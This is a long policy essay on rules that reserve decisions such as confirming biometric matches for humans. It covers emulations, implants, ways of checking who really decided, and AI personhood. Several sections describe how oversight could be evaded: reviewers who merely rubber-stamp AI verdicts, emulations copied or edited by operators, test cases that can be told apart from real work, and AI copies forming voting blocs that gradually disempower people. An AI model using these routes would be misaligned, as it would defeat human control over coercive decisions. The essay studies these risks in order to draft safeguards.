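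| Independence requirements | Pairs that share errors or an operator | Later edits that make a pair more alike |
| A ban on editing in office | An operator changing a verdict by changing the decider | An operator choosing among unedited runs |

A rule of one vote per original would count all the copies of a person, and the person herself if she is alive, as a single decider. The rule is easy to state and avoids having to settle which of them is really her, but it needs a procedure for disagreements. Since a wrong match can harm someone, a rejection by any copy could count as a rejection by them all, if the operator had to report every run. This would also invalidate the single confirmation that the operator got by running an emulation 22 times.

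A limit on copies would be harder to enforce, because a running copy can be hidden in any data centre powerful enough to hold it. The limit should apply when a copy is made, because if emulations have moral status, ordering an operator to delete surplus copies afterwards might mean ordering killings. A limit on caseload is also needed, or the operator could run each copy faster.

Independence requirements come closest to serving the purpose of Article 14(5), which is to catch errors. A regulator could require the two emulations to have different originals, developers and operators, and then test how often both miss the same false match. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, the pair would have to review about 30,000 false matches without both missing the same one. At one minute per match, two human officers would each need 500 hours. Two emulations running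 at 1,000 times human speed would need half an hour. Emulations could therefore meet this requirement more easily than people, as long as they couldn't tell the test from real work.

A ban on editing would have to allow repairs, since all software has faults, and ordinary learning. A workable version would suspend the emulation during any repair and require it to pass the examination again before returning, much as a pilot needs a new medical certificate after a serious illness. The operator should not decide what counts as a repair.

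One vote per original and a tested limit on shared mistakes would be mostly enough for a rule that exists only to catch errors. A rule meant to keep power dispersed would need the limits on copies and caseload and the ban on editing at least as much. Even with all these remedies, an emulation would not risk wrongful arrest at a railway station, so a legislature that cared about reciprocity could still refuse to admit one, however accurate and independent it was.

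## Checking who or what made the decision

Suppose a suspect's lawyer asks a police force to prove that two people confirmed the match that led to his arrest. The force produces a record with two names, two times and the word "confirmed" twice. The lawyer should ask whether two eligible people were there, whether each of them made the decision, and whether somebody else was controlling their judgment. These questions need separate checks. A fingerprint can prove that an officer touched the scanner, but she may not have looked at the faces, or may have looked at them through software that somebody had tuned to reassure her.

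### Whether an eligible person was there

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show websites that they are human without giving their names. First an issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. In a typical design, her phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a second number computed from it, which the issuer adds to a list. When she visits a website, her phone proves that it holds the secret behind one of the numbers on the list, without revealing which one. It also combines the secret with the website's name to make a pseudonym, which is always the same on that website and different on every other. The website can therefore refuse her a second account without knowing who she is, and two websites can't tell that they have the same visitor. The scheme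 relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

Similar schemes are already in use. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential called World ID after scanning a person's irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. By about the end of 2026, EU countries must offer digital identity wallets that can prove a single fact about the holder, such as being over 18.

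Most police forces wouldn't need anonymous credentials, because they know their officers and can give them staff cards. But if the officers' names were secret, a lawyer could use these credentials to check that two different people had confirmed a match. Both credentials would have to come from the same issuer, because an officer with credentials from two issuers would have two pseudonyms and could pass as two people.

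A credential proves that a person once enrolled and that its present user has her secret number, but not that they are the same person. In 2023 there were reports of traders in China charging $30 or less for World IDs that people in poorer countries had obtained. Employers have similar trouble. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 companies under stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops at her home in Arizona, so that the work seemed to come from the United States.

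Asking for a fingerprint at every confirmation makes it harder to lend a credential, because the owner has to be present. It doesn't stop her from approving a verdict that an AI agent reached. Adler and colleagues want people to be able to use credentials to vouch for agents that act for them. That is useful to someone booking a flight, but under Article 14(5) a police force has to prevent it.

Copies are a problem for only some credentials. An emulation of an officer would remember her PIN but would not have her fingerprints. If a legislature admitted emulations and gave each one a credential containing a secret number, copying an emulation might also copy its number. Both copies would then have the same pseudonym, which would enforce a rule of one vote per original, provided nobody gave the second copy its own credential.

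### Whether she made the decision

The easiest evidence to collect is how long the reviewer spent on the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A very short time is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't make the decision, but a long time is much weaker evidence that she did. She can leave the file open while she does something else, and her employer can program the "confirm" button to stay disabled for half a minute.

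Faking written reasons used to take some effort, though not always much. During the American foreclosure crisis, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, often swearing to facts he had not checked. A language model can now write a plausible reason for either verdict in seconds. Instead of relying on written reasons, an inspector could choose a few cases and ask the officer to explain them in person the next day.

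Even honest explanations can be wrong. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. An officer whose decoder had recorded "confirm" when she meant "reject" might likewise sincerely defend the wrong verdict. Her reasons are therefore better evidence if she gives them before she sees what the system recorded.

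Planted test cases are harder to fake. Airport X-ray machines already use them, adding pictures of weapons to images of real bags. Suppose a police force plants ten false matches in an officer's queue and requires her to reject at least six. An officer who usually catches 80 percent of false matches will pass about 97 percent of the time, while one who catches 30 percent will pass about 5 percent of the time. So ten cases are enough to tell a careful officer from a careless one. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 70 percent with similar confidence would take about 200 cases.

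The tests may also help officers notice false matches that weren't planted, by making false matches less rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 30 percent of them when only 1 percent of the images contained one, compared with 7 percent when half did. But an officer who learns to recognise the planted matches can be careful only with those, and one who secretly consults a second program will pass without using her own judgment. The force would need to take the planted matches from the same cameras as the others, control what other software officers can use, and withdraw each planted match before anyone acts on it.

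Overrides show that an officer changed the result, but a force that rewards overrides will get more of them, right or wrong. A vendor can also make oversight look active by letting obviously bad matches into the queue for officers to reject. An experiment gives better evidence. Using pairs of faces with a known answer, an inspector could tell half the officers that the software recommends confirming the match and the other half that it recommends rejecting it. If 90 percent of the first group confirm and only 20 percent of the second do, the recommendation determined the verdict at least 70 percent of the time. Officers should agree beforehand to occasional tests like this, because the inspector has to lie to some of them.

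### Who could have shaped her judgment

Even if an officer studies both faces and reaches her own verdict, the people who run her equipment can still influence how she thinks. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, addressed this danger in September 2026 in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. The group is less concerned with any one device than with "neuro-AI infrastructures", the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. It thinks these systems could infer someone's mental state, adapt to it, and shape their thinking through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that the technology's capabilities are still uneven.

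Feedback could change an officer's standards without anyone intending it. Suppose she wears a headset that detects hesitation, and its maker trains the software to help her finish faster. Whenever she hesitates, the software makes a change, such as enlarging the confidence score, and records whether she then moves on sooner. After several thousand matches, it can predict well what will settle her doubts. Because confirming a match takes less time than writing up a rejection, she gradually confirms more. Software could learn much of this from her mouse movements, so the same check should apply to officers who don't use a headset.

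A police force can look for such changes by testing officers before and after each update. Suppose an officer confirms 40 percent of 200 doubtful matches before an update and 55 percent of a similar set after it. Chance would rarely produce so large a rise. But 15 updates that each added one percentage point would have the same total effect, and the force would probably miss each one. It should therefore compare each version of the software with the first. It should also compare the officer with colleagues who don't use the software, since officers' standards also change for ordinary reasons.

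The force also needs to know who can update the software and what they gain from it. A company that charges for each match it processes has a reason to prefer officers who work quickly. An implant's maker also has power over the user, because she depends on its support. Curtis's *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* cites a 2022 report in *Nature* that companies had closed or withdrawn support, leaving patients with implants they could no longer get maintained. An officer who would lose her speech if a company stopped its updates might hesitate to reject matches made by that company's software.

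Regulators have not yet worked out who should check any of this. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the European Group on Ethics wants people protected from disproportionate control when others use their brain data, or inferences from it, in important decisions. It also wants a review of whether EU law is adequate. RAND finds that no current regulatory framework fully covers coercion in competitive settings or accountability over a device's whole life. Until a framework does, a police force would have to put these conditions in its contracts.

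### Reading the brain as a check

A more direct check would be to read the officer's brain for signs of attention, doubt or deceit. Police in India have tried something like this on suspects since the 2000s. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software analyses the readings for signs that he experienced the events. An Indian government committee called the method "sub-optimal" in 2008, as Moens reports, yet police have used it in hundreds of serious cases. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing someone to take a related test breaches the right against self-incrimination.

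The UN Secretary-General now recommends that states prohibit all compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice. The ban would cover detecting lies, decoding thoughts or intentions, and altering brain activity (Inside BCI, 2026). People could still consent, but they would have to be free to withdraw, and courts should examine their consent closely because people in a police station or prison are under pressure. The recommendations don't bind governments. The Secretary-General's report also warns that treating brain signals as direct evidence of thoughts "could undermine how we understand and value each of us" (quoted in Global Issues, *Could your brain data be used against you?*, 2026).

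Suspects and defendants are the most obvious people to protect from compulsory neurotechnology in the justice system, but a police force that made its officers wear headsets to prove they were concentrating would also be using it compulsorily. The science behind this is also weak, and the force would learn more about whether officers were paying attention by planting test cases in their work.

An officer with a speech implant is a harder case, because she can't work unless her device reads her brain. Its recordings might be the best evidence of whether she meant "confirm" or "reject". They might also show momentary dislike for the suspect that she noticed and set aside, which his lawyer could use to attack a verdict she had reached properly. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* describes a British citizens' jury of 20 people who considered such data in 2026. They thought it differed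 from other personal data because it captures subconscious thoughts and intentions that people can't fully control.

This is the main argument for *mental privacy*, the right to keep private one's thoughts and the brain signals that may reveal them. A reasonable compromise would be to record what the screen showed the officer, what she approved and which version of the software she was using. The raw signals would stay under her control. If a dispute depended on them, she could let an independent examiner see them, but her employer should not be allowed to treat a refusal as an admission.

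### What a ban on implants would do

A legislature could avoid many of these checks by barring anyone with a brain implant from making reserved decisions, but the ban would mostly affect patients. In 2024 a man with locked-in syndrome, which leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, addressed a UN conference through a brain-computer interface, according to UN News (2025). A loosely worded ban might also cover a judge with a cochlear implant, which restores hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve.

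Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them access to the support they need to exercise it, and protect that support from conflicts of interest and undue influence. Under Article 12, then, a person can have help with a decision and still be the one who makes it. The article requires much the same protection against outside control as the third check. Legal capacity is mainly about a person's own rights and affairs, so Article 12 doesn't entitle anyone to a particular job. Other articles cover employment and public life.

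The committee that monitors the convention has considered a close parallel. Officials in New South Wales called Gemma Beasley, who is deaf, for jury service but would not provide a sign-language interpreter, partly because a thirteenth person in the jury room might compromise the secrecy of deliberations. In 2016 the committee found that Australia had breached the convention's articles on equality and public life, among others. England and Wales changed their law in 2022 to let an interpreter join a deaf juror in the jury room, and made it an offence for the interpreter to influence the deliberations. A legislature could likewise admit a decoder and forbid anyone to use it to influence the verdict.

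Britain's Equality Act 2010 would make a ban hard for an employer to defend. The Act's test for disability disregards the benefit of treatment and most aids, so an officer whose implant restores her speech still counts as disabled. Her employer must make reasonable adjustments for her, and may not treat her unfavourably because of something arising from her disability unless this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing wrongful arrests is a legitimate aim, but a blanket ban is hardly proportionate if a test could show that her confirmations are reliable.

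However, the Act generally doesn't prevent an employer from doing what another statute requires. If Parliament wrote the ban into a human-decision rule, the police force could enforce it without breaching the Act, and the officer would need to rely on human rights law instead, so a drafter can't assume that equality law will correct an overbroad definition.

### A benefits officer, a judge and a military commander

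Most of the claims a benefits officer decides have a correct answer that somebody can establish, so planted claims can be used to test her decisions. If she handles 1,000 claims a month, ten planted ones add only 1 percent to her work. These tests, an ordinary staff login and a log of software updates should be enough, because a claimant who loses money through a wrong refusal can appeal and get it back. The planted claims should include some that the software wrongly approves, since nobody appeals against a payment they weren't entitled to.

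A judge hears far fewer cases, and many have no agreed answer. Whoever wrote test cases for her would also be telling her what the right verdicts were, which is a dangerous power to give a government. Public hearings already show that she is present, and her questions give some evidence that she is following the argument. Her published reasons let a higher court correct her, even if they can't prove that she wrote them. The UN special rapporteur on judicial independence (2025) says judges already use AI tools, often in an ad hoc way. Judges should therefore tell the parties which tools they used for a decision. The courts themselves should run those tools and check any implant software, because a ministry that could update a judge's equipment could influence cases against the government.

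Military commanders may have only minutes to make an irreversible decision. Armed forces are good at the first check, confirming that an order is authentic, and an American missile crew cannot launch until codes have confirmed this. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for such a crew, asked how he could know that the president who gave the order was sane. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The codes could not show whether a president was sane, and they would not show whether someone had tampered with a president's implant.

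The American military screens and monitors the people who handle its nuclear weapons, and can suspend them for medical reasons, including the effects of medication. It could extend this to implants by testing every software update before a tour of duty and disabling the device's outside connections until the tour ended. The Australian Human Rights Commission wants legal reviews of military neurotechnology, according to Digital Watch's *Protecting human rights in neurotechnology*. Such a review could set these conditions before anyone with an implant took up a post.

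Britain's ban on disability discrimination at work doesn't cover service in the armed forces, so the forces have more freedom than other employers to exclude people with implants. Excluding them may be justified for a launch crew, because an enemy would have a strong reason to attack the implant and colleagues would have little time to notice. It would be much harder to justify for an officer who plans strikes days in advance and has to defend each choice of target to other people.

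## Widening the definition without emptying the rule

Tests, logs and contracts can help to show whether an eligible officer made a decision, but not whether a legislature should make anyone else eligible. Some people will argue that ordinary humans can no longer do the job well enough. Others will argue that admitting one new kind of decider will lead to admitting all of them.

### Why a wider boundary might keep humans in charge

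Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), describes how people could lose control of public decisions while still signing them. *Algocracy* means government organised around algorithms, which gather and sort the information officials act on and so limit how far anyone can take part. Danaher thinks the legitimacy of a coercive decision depends partly on its results and partly on whether people can understand it and contribute to it. An algorithm might improve the results by a method nobody can follow. A tax inspector who doesn't know why software picked someone for an audit can sign the letter but has no good grounds for refusing.

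If the law lets only unmodified humans decide, this problem gets worse as the software gets harder to follow. The legislature eventually has to choose between worse decisions and human approval that is only a formality. A wider definition might avoid that choice by letting humans, or *continuers* (beings that carry on a particular human's life), make the better decisions. An emulation of the inspector running at 1,000 times human speed could spend what felt like a month studying why the software picked one taxpayer, and report back within the hour. This would take a great deal of patience but no ability that the inspector lacked.

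Danaher doubts that any remedy of this kind would be enough alone. If the law requires human review, power may pass to the few experts who understand the systems, a form of *epistocracy* (rule by the knowledgeable). Enhancement could make more people capable of review. But modest enhancement, which raises people to about the limit of present human ability, wouldn't help with a method that no human can understand. The technology would also have to exist, reach everyone and come with a lot of public education.

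Another drawback of personal AI assistants is that in public life, as in chess, people might get better results by giving up their own judgment and following the assistant. When Danaher wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but a top player could be a poor partner because she second-guessed the computer too often.

Danaher's objection to merging with machines matters most for emulations. Copying the inspector's mind onto a computer would preserve her limits along with the rest of her. To understand the algorithms, she and everyone else might have to join their minds to them. Danaher doubts that people would remain separate individuals after this, and the aim is for separate individuals to participate. So the changes that would help her most might also leave the weakest grounds for calling the result a continuer.

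This dilemma is real but less strict than it sounds, because understanding comes in degrees. Extra time would let the emulated inspector check far more of the software's work without joining her mind to anything, but it wouldn't help if the method had no explanation short enough for a humanlike mind to hold. Danaher ends by favouring both a law that permits only reviewable systems and enhancement that lets more people review them, though he is pessimistic about getting the technology in time. His argument gives a legislature a good reason not to exclude enhanced or implanted people, but a weaker reason to admit emulations, which would bring risks he doesn't discuss.

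### How a wider boundary might leave nothing reserved

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They distinguish the personhood of humans, which rests on what humans are, from the personhood of companies, which is a practical convenience. They argue that human personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain, and that current AI systems are unlikely to have one. Their recommendations include keeping AI under the control of natural persons, registering AI systems, and making the systems' decisions readable in court.

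Hoel's own summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), gives the simplest version of the danger, which is that AI systems with the right to vote could copy themselves and would soon outnumber human voters. AI systems with lesser rights could campaign for greater ones.

The two halves of this argument lead to different conclusions about emulations. A faithful copy of a human brain is a much better candidate than a chatbot for the kind of consciousness that Hoel and Aguirre require, so it might deserve the protections they would deny to present AI. But its operator could copy it as easily as a chatbot, which is still a reason to withhold authority from it.

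Requiring natural-person control also protects humans only while "natural person" keeps its present meaning. *MVP* (2025), a preprint, proposes a single change to that meaning, so that the term "shall include any entity capable of consciousness, selfhood, and rational agency". Many statutes in the G7 countries use the term, so the change would extend civil rights through all of them without further amendment. *MVP* presents this as the proposal's main advantage, but it is the main problem for anyone applying a human-decision rule. A legislature that wanted to protect conscious software from abuse would also make it eligible to confirm biometric matches, without any debate about whether two programs should be able to send a man to a police cell.

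The proposed definition would also make protection less secure for some humans. It counts all humans as natural persons, but grants legal standing and autonomy by degree of selfhood, on scales set by a regulator. A woman with advanced dementia might have less legal standing than a program. If the regulator took a broad view of consciousness, companies and termite colonies could qualify for some rights.

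*MVP* acknowledges that someone could create new instances of an AI to form a voting bloc. It proposes making each instance wait until voting age to vote, but concedes that this only postpones the problem. An operator who started a million instances in 2030 would have a million voters in 2048.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a similar result could come about without AI holding any rights. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to correct them. A rule that reserves decisions for humans preserves one of these needs by law, though it preserves very little if the humans only click "confirm". Counting emulations as human could remove that need.

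### A vote that changes the voters

A warning that one step will lead to another isn't worth much unless someone can explain how. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways this can happen, one of which is that the earlier decision changes who holds political power.

Suppose a community of 100 voters is deciding whom else to admit. Sixty would admit emulations, and 45 would admit AI agents that imitate people. If they voted today, only the emulations would get in. Twenty emulations join, and all favour the agents. The agents now have 65 votes out of 120, so they get in as well. None of the original voters has changed their mind, and 55 still object.

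The result depends on the emulations voting almost as a bloc. The agents have 45 votes from the original voters, so they need at least 16 of the 20 emulations to reach 61, the smallest majority of 120. If the emulations divided as the original voters did, nine would support the agents, who would lose with 54 votes. Large human groups seldom vote almost as a bloc. American politicians who expected women to do so after 1920 found that they mostly didn't. Recent copies of one person might well all vote the same way, in which case admitting 11 of them would be enough.

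Current opinion is much further from a majority. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. If only 11 of the original 100 voters supported the agents, admitting them would take 79 newcomers, all in favour. A data centre could produce such a bloc, which no ordinary change to the franchise is likely to do.

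Some of the original voters might foresee this. At least 15 of the 60 who would admit emulations must oppose the agents, since the agents have only 45 supporters. If ten of those 15 voted against the emulations to keep the agents out, the emulations would get 50 votes and fail. Fear of a slippery slope would then have done harm even though the agents were never admitted, because the community would have excluded the emulations for how they might vote and not for any defect of their own.

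Volokh's other mechanisms don't depend on new voters. A first step can make the next one cheaper. For example, a city that already has cameras only has to add software to recognise faces. A police force that had built a register and an examination for emulations could extend them to AI agents at little cost. People may also take the law's approval of emulations as evidence that similar programs are harmless.

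Widening the definition can also empty the rule through claims to equal treatment. If a legislature admits emulations because they are accurate, any equally accurate program has the same claim. Drafters should therefore state the reason for admission in the statute. If the reason is that each emulation continues the life of a born human, a language model has no such claim, however well it does in tests.

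Enhanced people and people with implants pose little of this problem. They already vote and hold office, so recognising that they remain eligible adds nobody to the electorate.

### Women in the Canadian Senate

Supporters of a wider boundary can point to *Edwards v. Canada*, the 1929 case that opened the Canadian Senate to women. The constitution of 1867 allowed "qualified persons" to become senators, and Canada's Supreme Court had held that this excluded women because they could not hold public office when the text was written. When five women from Alberta appealed, the Privy Council compared the constitution to a living tree that could grow within its natural limits, and said that those who would exclude women had to justify it.

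Under the wider reading, senators still had to meet the requirements of age, property and residence, and none of the Senate's purposes depended on its members being men.

According to Brakel, a group called the United Foundation for AI Rights has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote. Brakel objects that such comparisons present companies' risk management as a civil rights cause. That may be true of some companies, but people can support a good cause for bad reasons. A better objection is that AI systems, unlike women, could be manufactured by the million before an election, or edited if they voted the wrong way. Women were also already subject to the laws that senators made.

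An officer with a speech implant is in a similar position to the women of 1929, because she too is a member of the community whom others might exclude over a physical difference. The comparison only partly fits an emulation, which might remember a lifetime under the community's laws and feel the exclusion keenly, but which its operator could copy and edit.

The Privy Council widened "persons" without any vote in the Canadian Parliament, and a later court could widen "natural persons" the same way. A legislature that wants to make this choice itself should define the term in the rule.

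### Companies as persons

Opponents of a wider boundary often point to companies. In 1602 the Dutch East India Company gained the ability to own property, make contracts and sue, and Brakel treats it as the first modern example of corporate personhood. Brakel calls this personhood "thin" because it falls well short of free speech or the vote. Companies in the United States now have broader rights, since the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the constitution protects their independent spending on elections. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argues that corporate rights have mainly weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

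Courts could extend the same reasoning to AI. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy and thinks the rights of companies could support a plausible argument for AI personhood. Businesses have already used free speech arguments to protect AI. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes how Character.AI asked a court to dismiss a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had talked to its chatbot for months. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Because the argument relied on users' rights, accepting it would not have given the chatbot any rights.

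Corporate history is also somewhat reassuring. Companies have gained many rights over four centuries, but they don't sit on juries or in parliaments. Even in the City of London, businesses take part in local elections only by appointing human voters. This counts against Hoel and Aguirre's claim that almost any rights lead to disempowerment, at least where the law keeps rights separate from authority.

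It also leaves room for the proposal in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), which aims to prevent violent conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. In a podcast interview about the article (AXRP, episode 44, 2025), Salib argues that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. Whether or not he is correct, none of those rights would let an AI confirm a match.

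The analogy with companies breaks down because they have so far acted through people, which may soon change. *Human Indignity* (2018) recounts an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that anyone can give an algorithm a company's rights by putting it in control of one. The algorithm could then set up more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, has a draft law that would openly permit something similar. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an "Artificial Intelligence Company" would need a human or another company as its owner, but no directors or employees. The state legislature returns to the proposal in January 2027.

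Article 14(5) would still exclude such a company, though a rule that asked only for approval by "a person" might not.

### What the safeguards cost

A legislature could widen the definition gradually, admitting new kinds of decision-maker for one type of decision at a time, starting with fraud checks and perhaps never reaching juries. This prevents the sudden spread that *MVP* advocates, and a mistake in one field need not affect the others. The drawback is that an emulation fit for twenty kinds of work would need twenty statutes, and the best-funded operators will probably get theirs first.

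Another safeguard is to require a co-signatory without any augmentation. This would require medical inspections, and it would insult an officer with an implant by treating her as though she needed supervision. A fairer rule would require a co-signatory only when the other decider is an emulation or some other being that was never born, and would accept any born human, augmented or not.

The harm a human co-signatory can do depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an emulation misses 1 false match in 100 and a human officer misses 1 in 5. If their errors are independent, only 1 false match in 500 gets past both. The officer may also reject 1 correct match in 20, but the police can look for more evidence. But when a hospital has to approve an urgent operation, a wrong refusal could kill the patient. A human co-signatory there who couldn't follow the emulation's reasoning would bring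 back the limits that the wider definition was meant to remove.

With separate majorities, the original voters and the newcomers would each have to approve a further admission. Even if all 20 emulations in the example supported the agents, the agents would be rejected if only 45 of the original 100 voters did. This stops newcomers from changing the electorate without the consent of the voters who admitted them, but it creates two classes of voter. Northern Ireland's Assembly uses a related system for some decisions, which need support from both unionist and nationalist members. Members who identify as neither have complained for years that their votes count for less.

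If the original voters kept their veto forever, a majority of them could keep the boundary unchanged for as long as they wished. The separate count should therefore lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years. That is reasonable for a group that grows slowly, but a group that can copy itself would also need a limit on copies, or it could outvote the original voters once the period ended.

Trial periods seem more modest. Delaware's draft would create a 30-month *sandbox*, a supervised scheme for trying out the new companies. Individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. Expiry by default is useful because supporters have to win a second vote, though by then the companies would have customers and lobbyists. Calendar time also suits emulations badly, since a 24-month trial would last 2,000 subjective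 years for one running at 1,000 times human speed. A trial measured by number of decisions would be fairer and more informative. The legislature should set the pass mark beforehand, because otherwise it could keep a successful group on trial forever.

Admitting emulations is harder to reverse once they can vote. Suppose 100 voters admit 20 emulations by 60 votes to 40. If ten supporters had changed their minds before that vote, the emulations would have been kept out. Removing them later by a majority of all 120 voters would require 21 supporters to change their minds, if the emulations all voted to stay. Letting only the original voters decide would make removal easier, but it would give the emulations a reason to vote as those voters wished. An emulated judge who could be removed this way would be no more independent than a human judge whom the government could dismiss at will.

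Alexander and Simon point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) that a state can dissolve a company at its discretion, whereas a natural person has rights it can't simply extinguish. They conclude that even if some future AI systems were natural persons, American law would still allow an off-switch in almost every case that matters for safety. The off-switch would have to suspend the system reversibly, preserve its state, and be used under fair procedures. They think permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

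Taking away authority is less drastic than either. A court can remove a judge from office without confining her, and it could bar an emulation from confirming matches while letting it run. If removal required proof, at a fair hearing, of misconduct or a failed test, an emulation could disagree with its superiors without risking its post. Revocation on those terms would allow the definition to be narrowed as well as widened.

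### Drafting a clause and trying to defeat it

A first draft might combine most of these safeguards:

> 1. Only a born human may make or confirm a reserved decision. A born human remains one, whatever anyone later does to her body or brain.
> 2. A statute may let another kind of decider make a decision that the statute names, for up to five years at a time.
> 3. A born human must confirm any decision that such a decider makes.
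> 4. All copies of one mind count as one decider.

Because the clause doesn't use the term "natural person", redefining that term elsewhere would not change who may decide.

The cheapest way a company could get around this draft is to have an AI agent reach the verdicts and pay one man to confirm 5,000 of them a day. He is a born human, so the arrangement satisfies the draft's first paragraph. The clause has to require that he examine each case himself, and an inspector has to test whether he does by using planted cases.

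A company could also take over an eligible officer. The second sentence protects a woman whose implants have changed her, but it would equally protect the body Gervais imagines, whose brain is a machine run by a company. It would be better to disqualify someone only while another person can directly alter her judgment without her free consent. Without the consent requirement, the rule would also exclude patients whose doctors adjust their stimulators. An employer could make consent a condition of the job, so "free" has to mean that she can refuse without losing her post.

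An operator could get round the fourth paragraph by editing each copy slightly and claiming that they were no longer copies. The clause should count all minds derived from the same original as a single decider. It should also count all minds under one operator's control as a single decider, because otherwise a company could use emulations of two different officers and tell both what to decide.

The police could get around the rule by rearranging the work. If the statute reserves only "confirming a match" for a human, officers might detain a man for an "identity check" on software's instructions, with no match confirmed until he was already in a cell. The statute should therefore name the outcome it guards against, such as detaining someone because of a biometric match.

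The last attack takes longer. Suppose emulations do so well that the police stop training human reviewers, apart from a few co-signatories. Every time the five-year permission expires, the legislature has to renew it, because too few trained humans are left to do the work. The law still reserves the decision for humans, but in practice emulations make it. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The clause could forbid renewal unless enough trained humans are ready to take over. Those humans would have to practise on real cases, which would be expensive, and ministers would be tempted to cut the funding in any year when the reviewers weren't needed.

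With these repairs, the clause would read:

> Only a born human who has examined the case herself may make or confirm a reserved decision. A born human remains one, whatever anyone later does to her body or brain. Nobody may decide while another person can directly alter their judgment without their free consent. A statute may admit another kind of decider to a decision that it names, for up to five years at a time. It must state the reason, and the legislature may renew the admission only if enough trained born humans could take over the work. A born human must also confirm any decision made by such a decider, and may refuse without penalty. All minds that derive from one original, or that one operator controls, count as one decider. A court may remove a decider's authority after a fair hearing, but removal does not permit anyone to delete the decider.

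A legislature could still repeal all of this by an ordinary majority. Putting the clause in a constitution would help, as would letting only born humans vote on changes to it, so that newcomers couldn't vote to remove the limits on their own power. Restricting those votes would fix the definition of who counts as human for that one decision, and an emulation with an excellent claim to wider authority would have no vote on whether to grant it. Women who wanted the vote were in the same position, since only men could give it to them, and many died before they got it.
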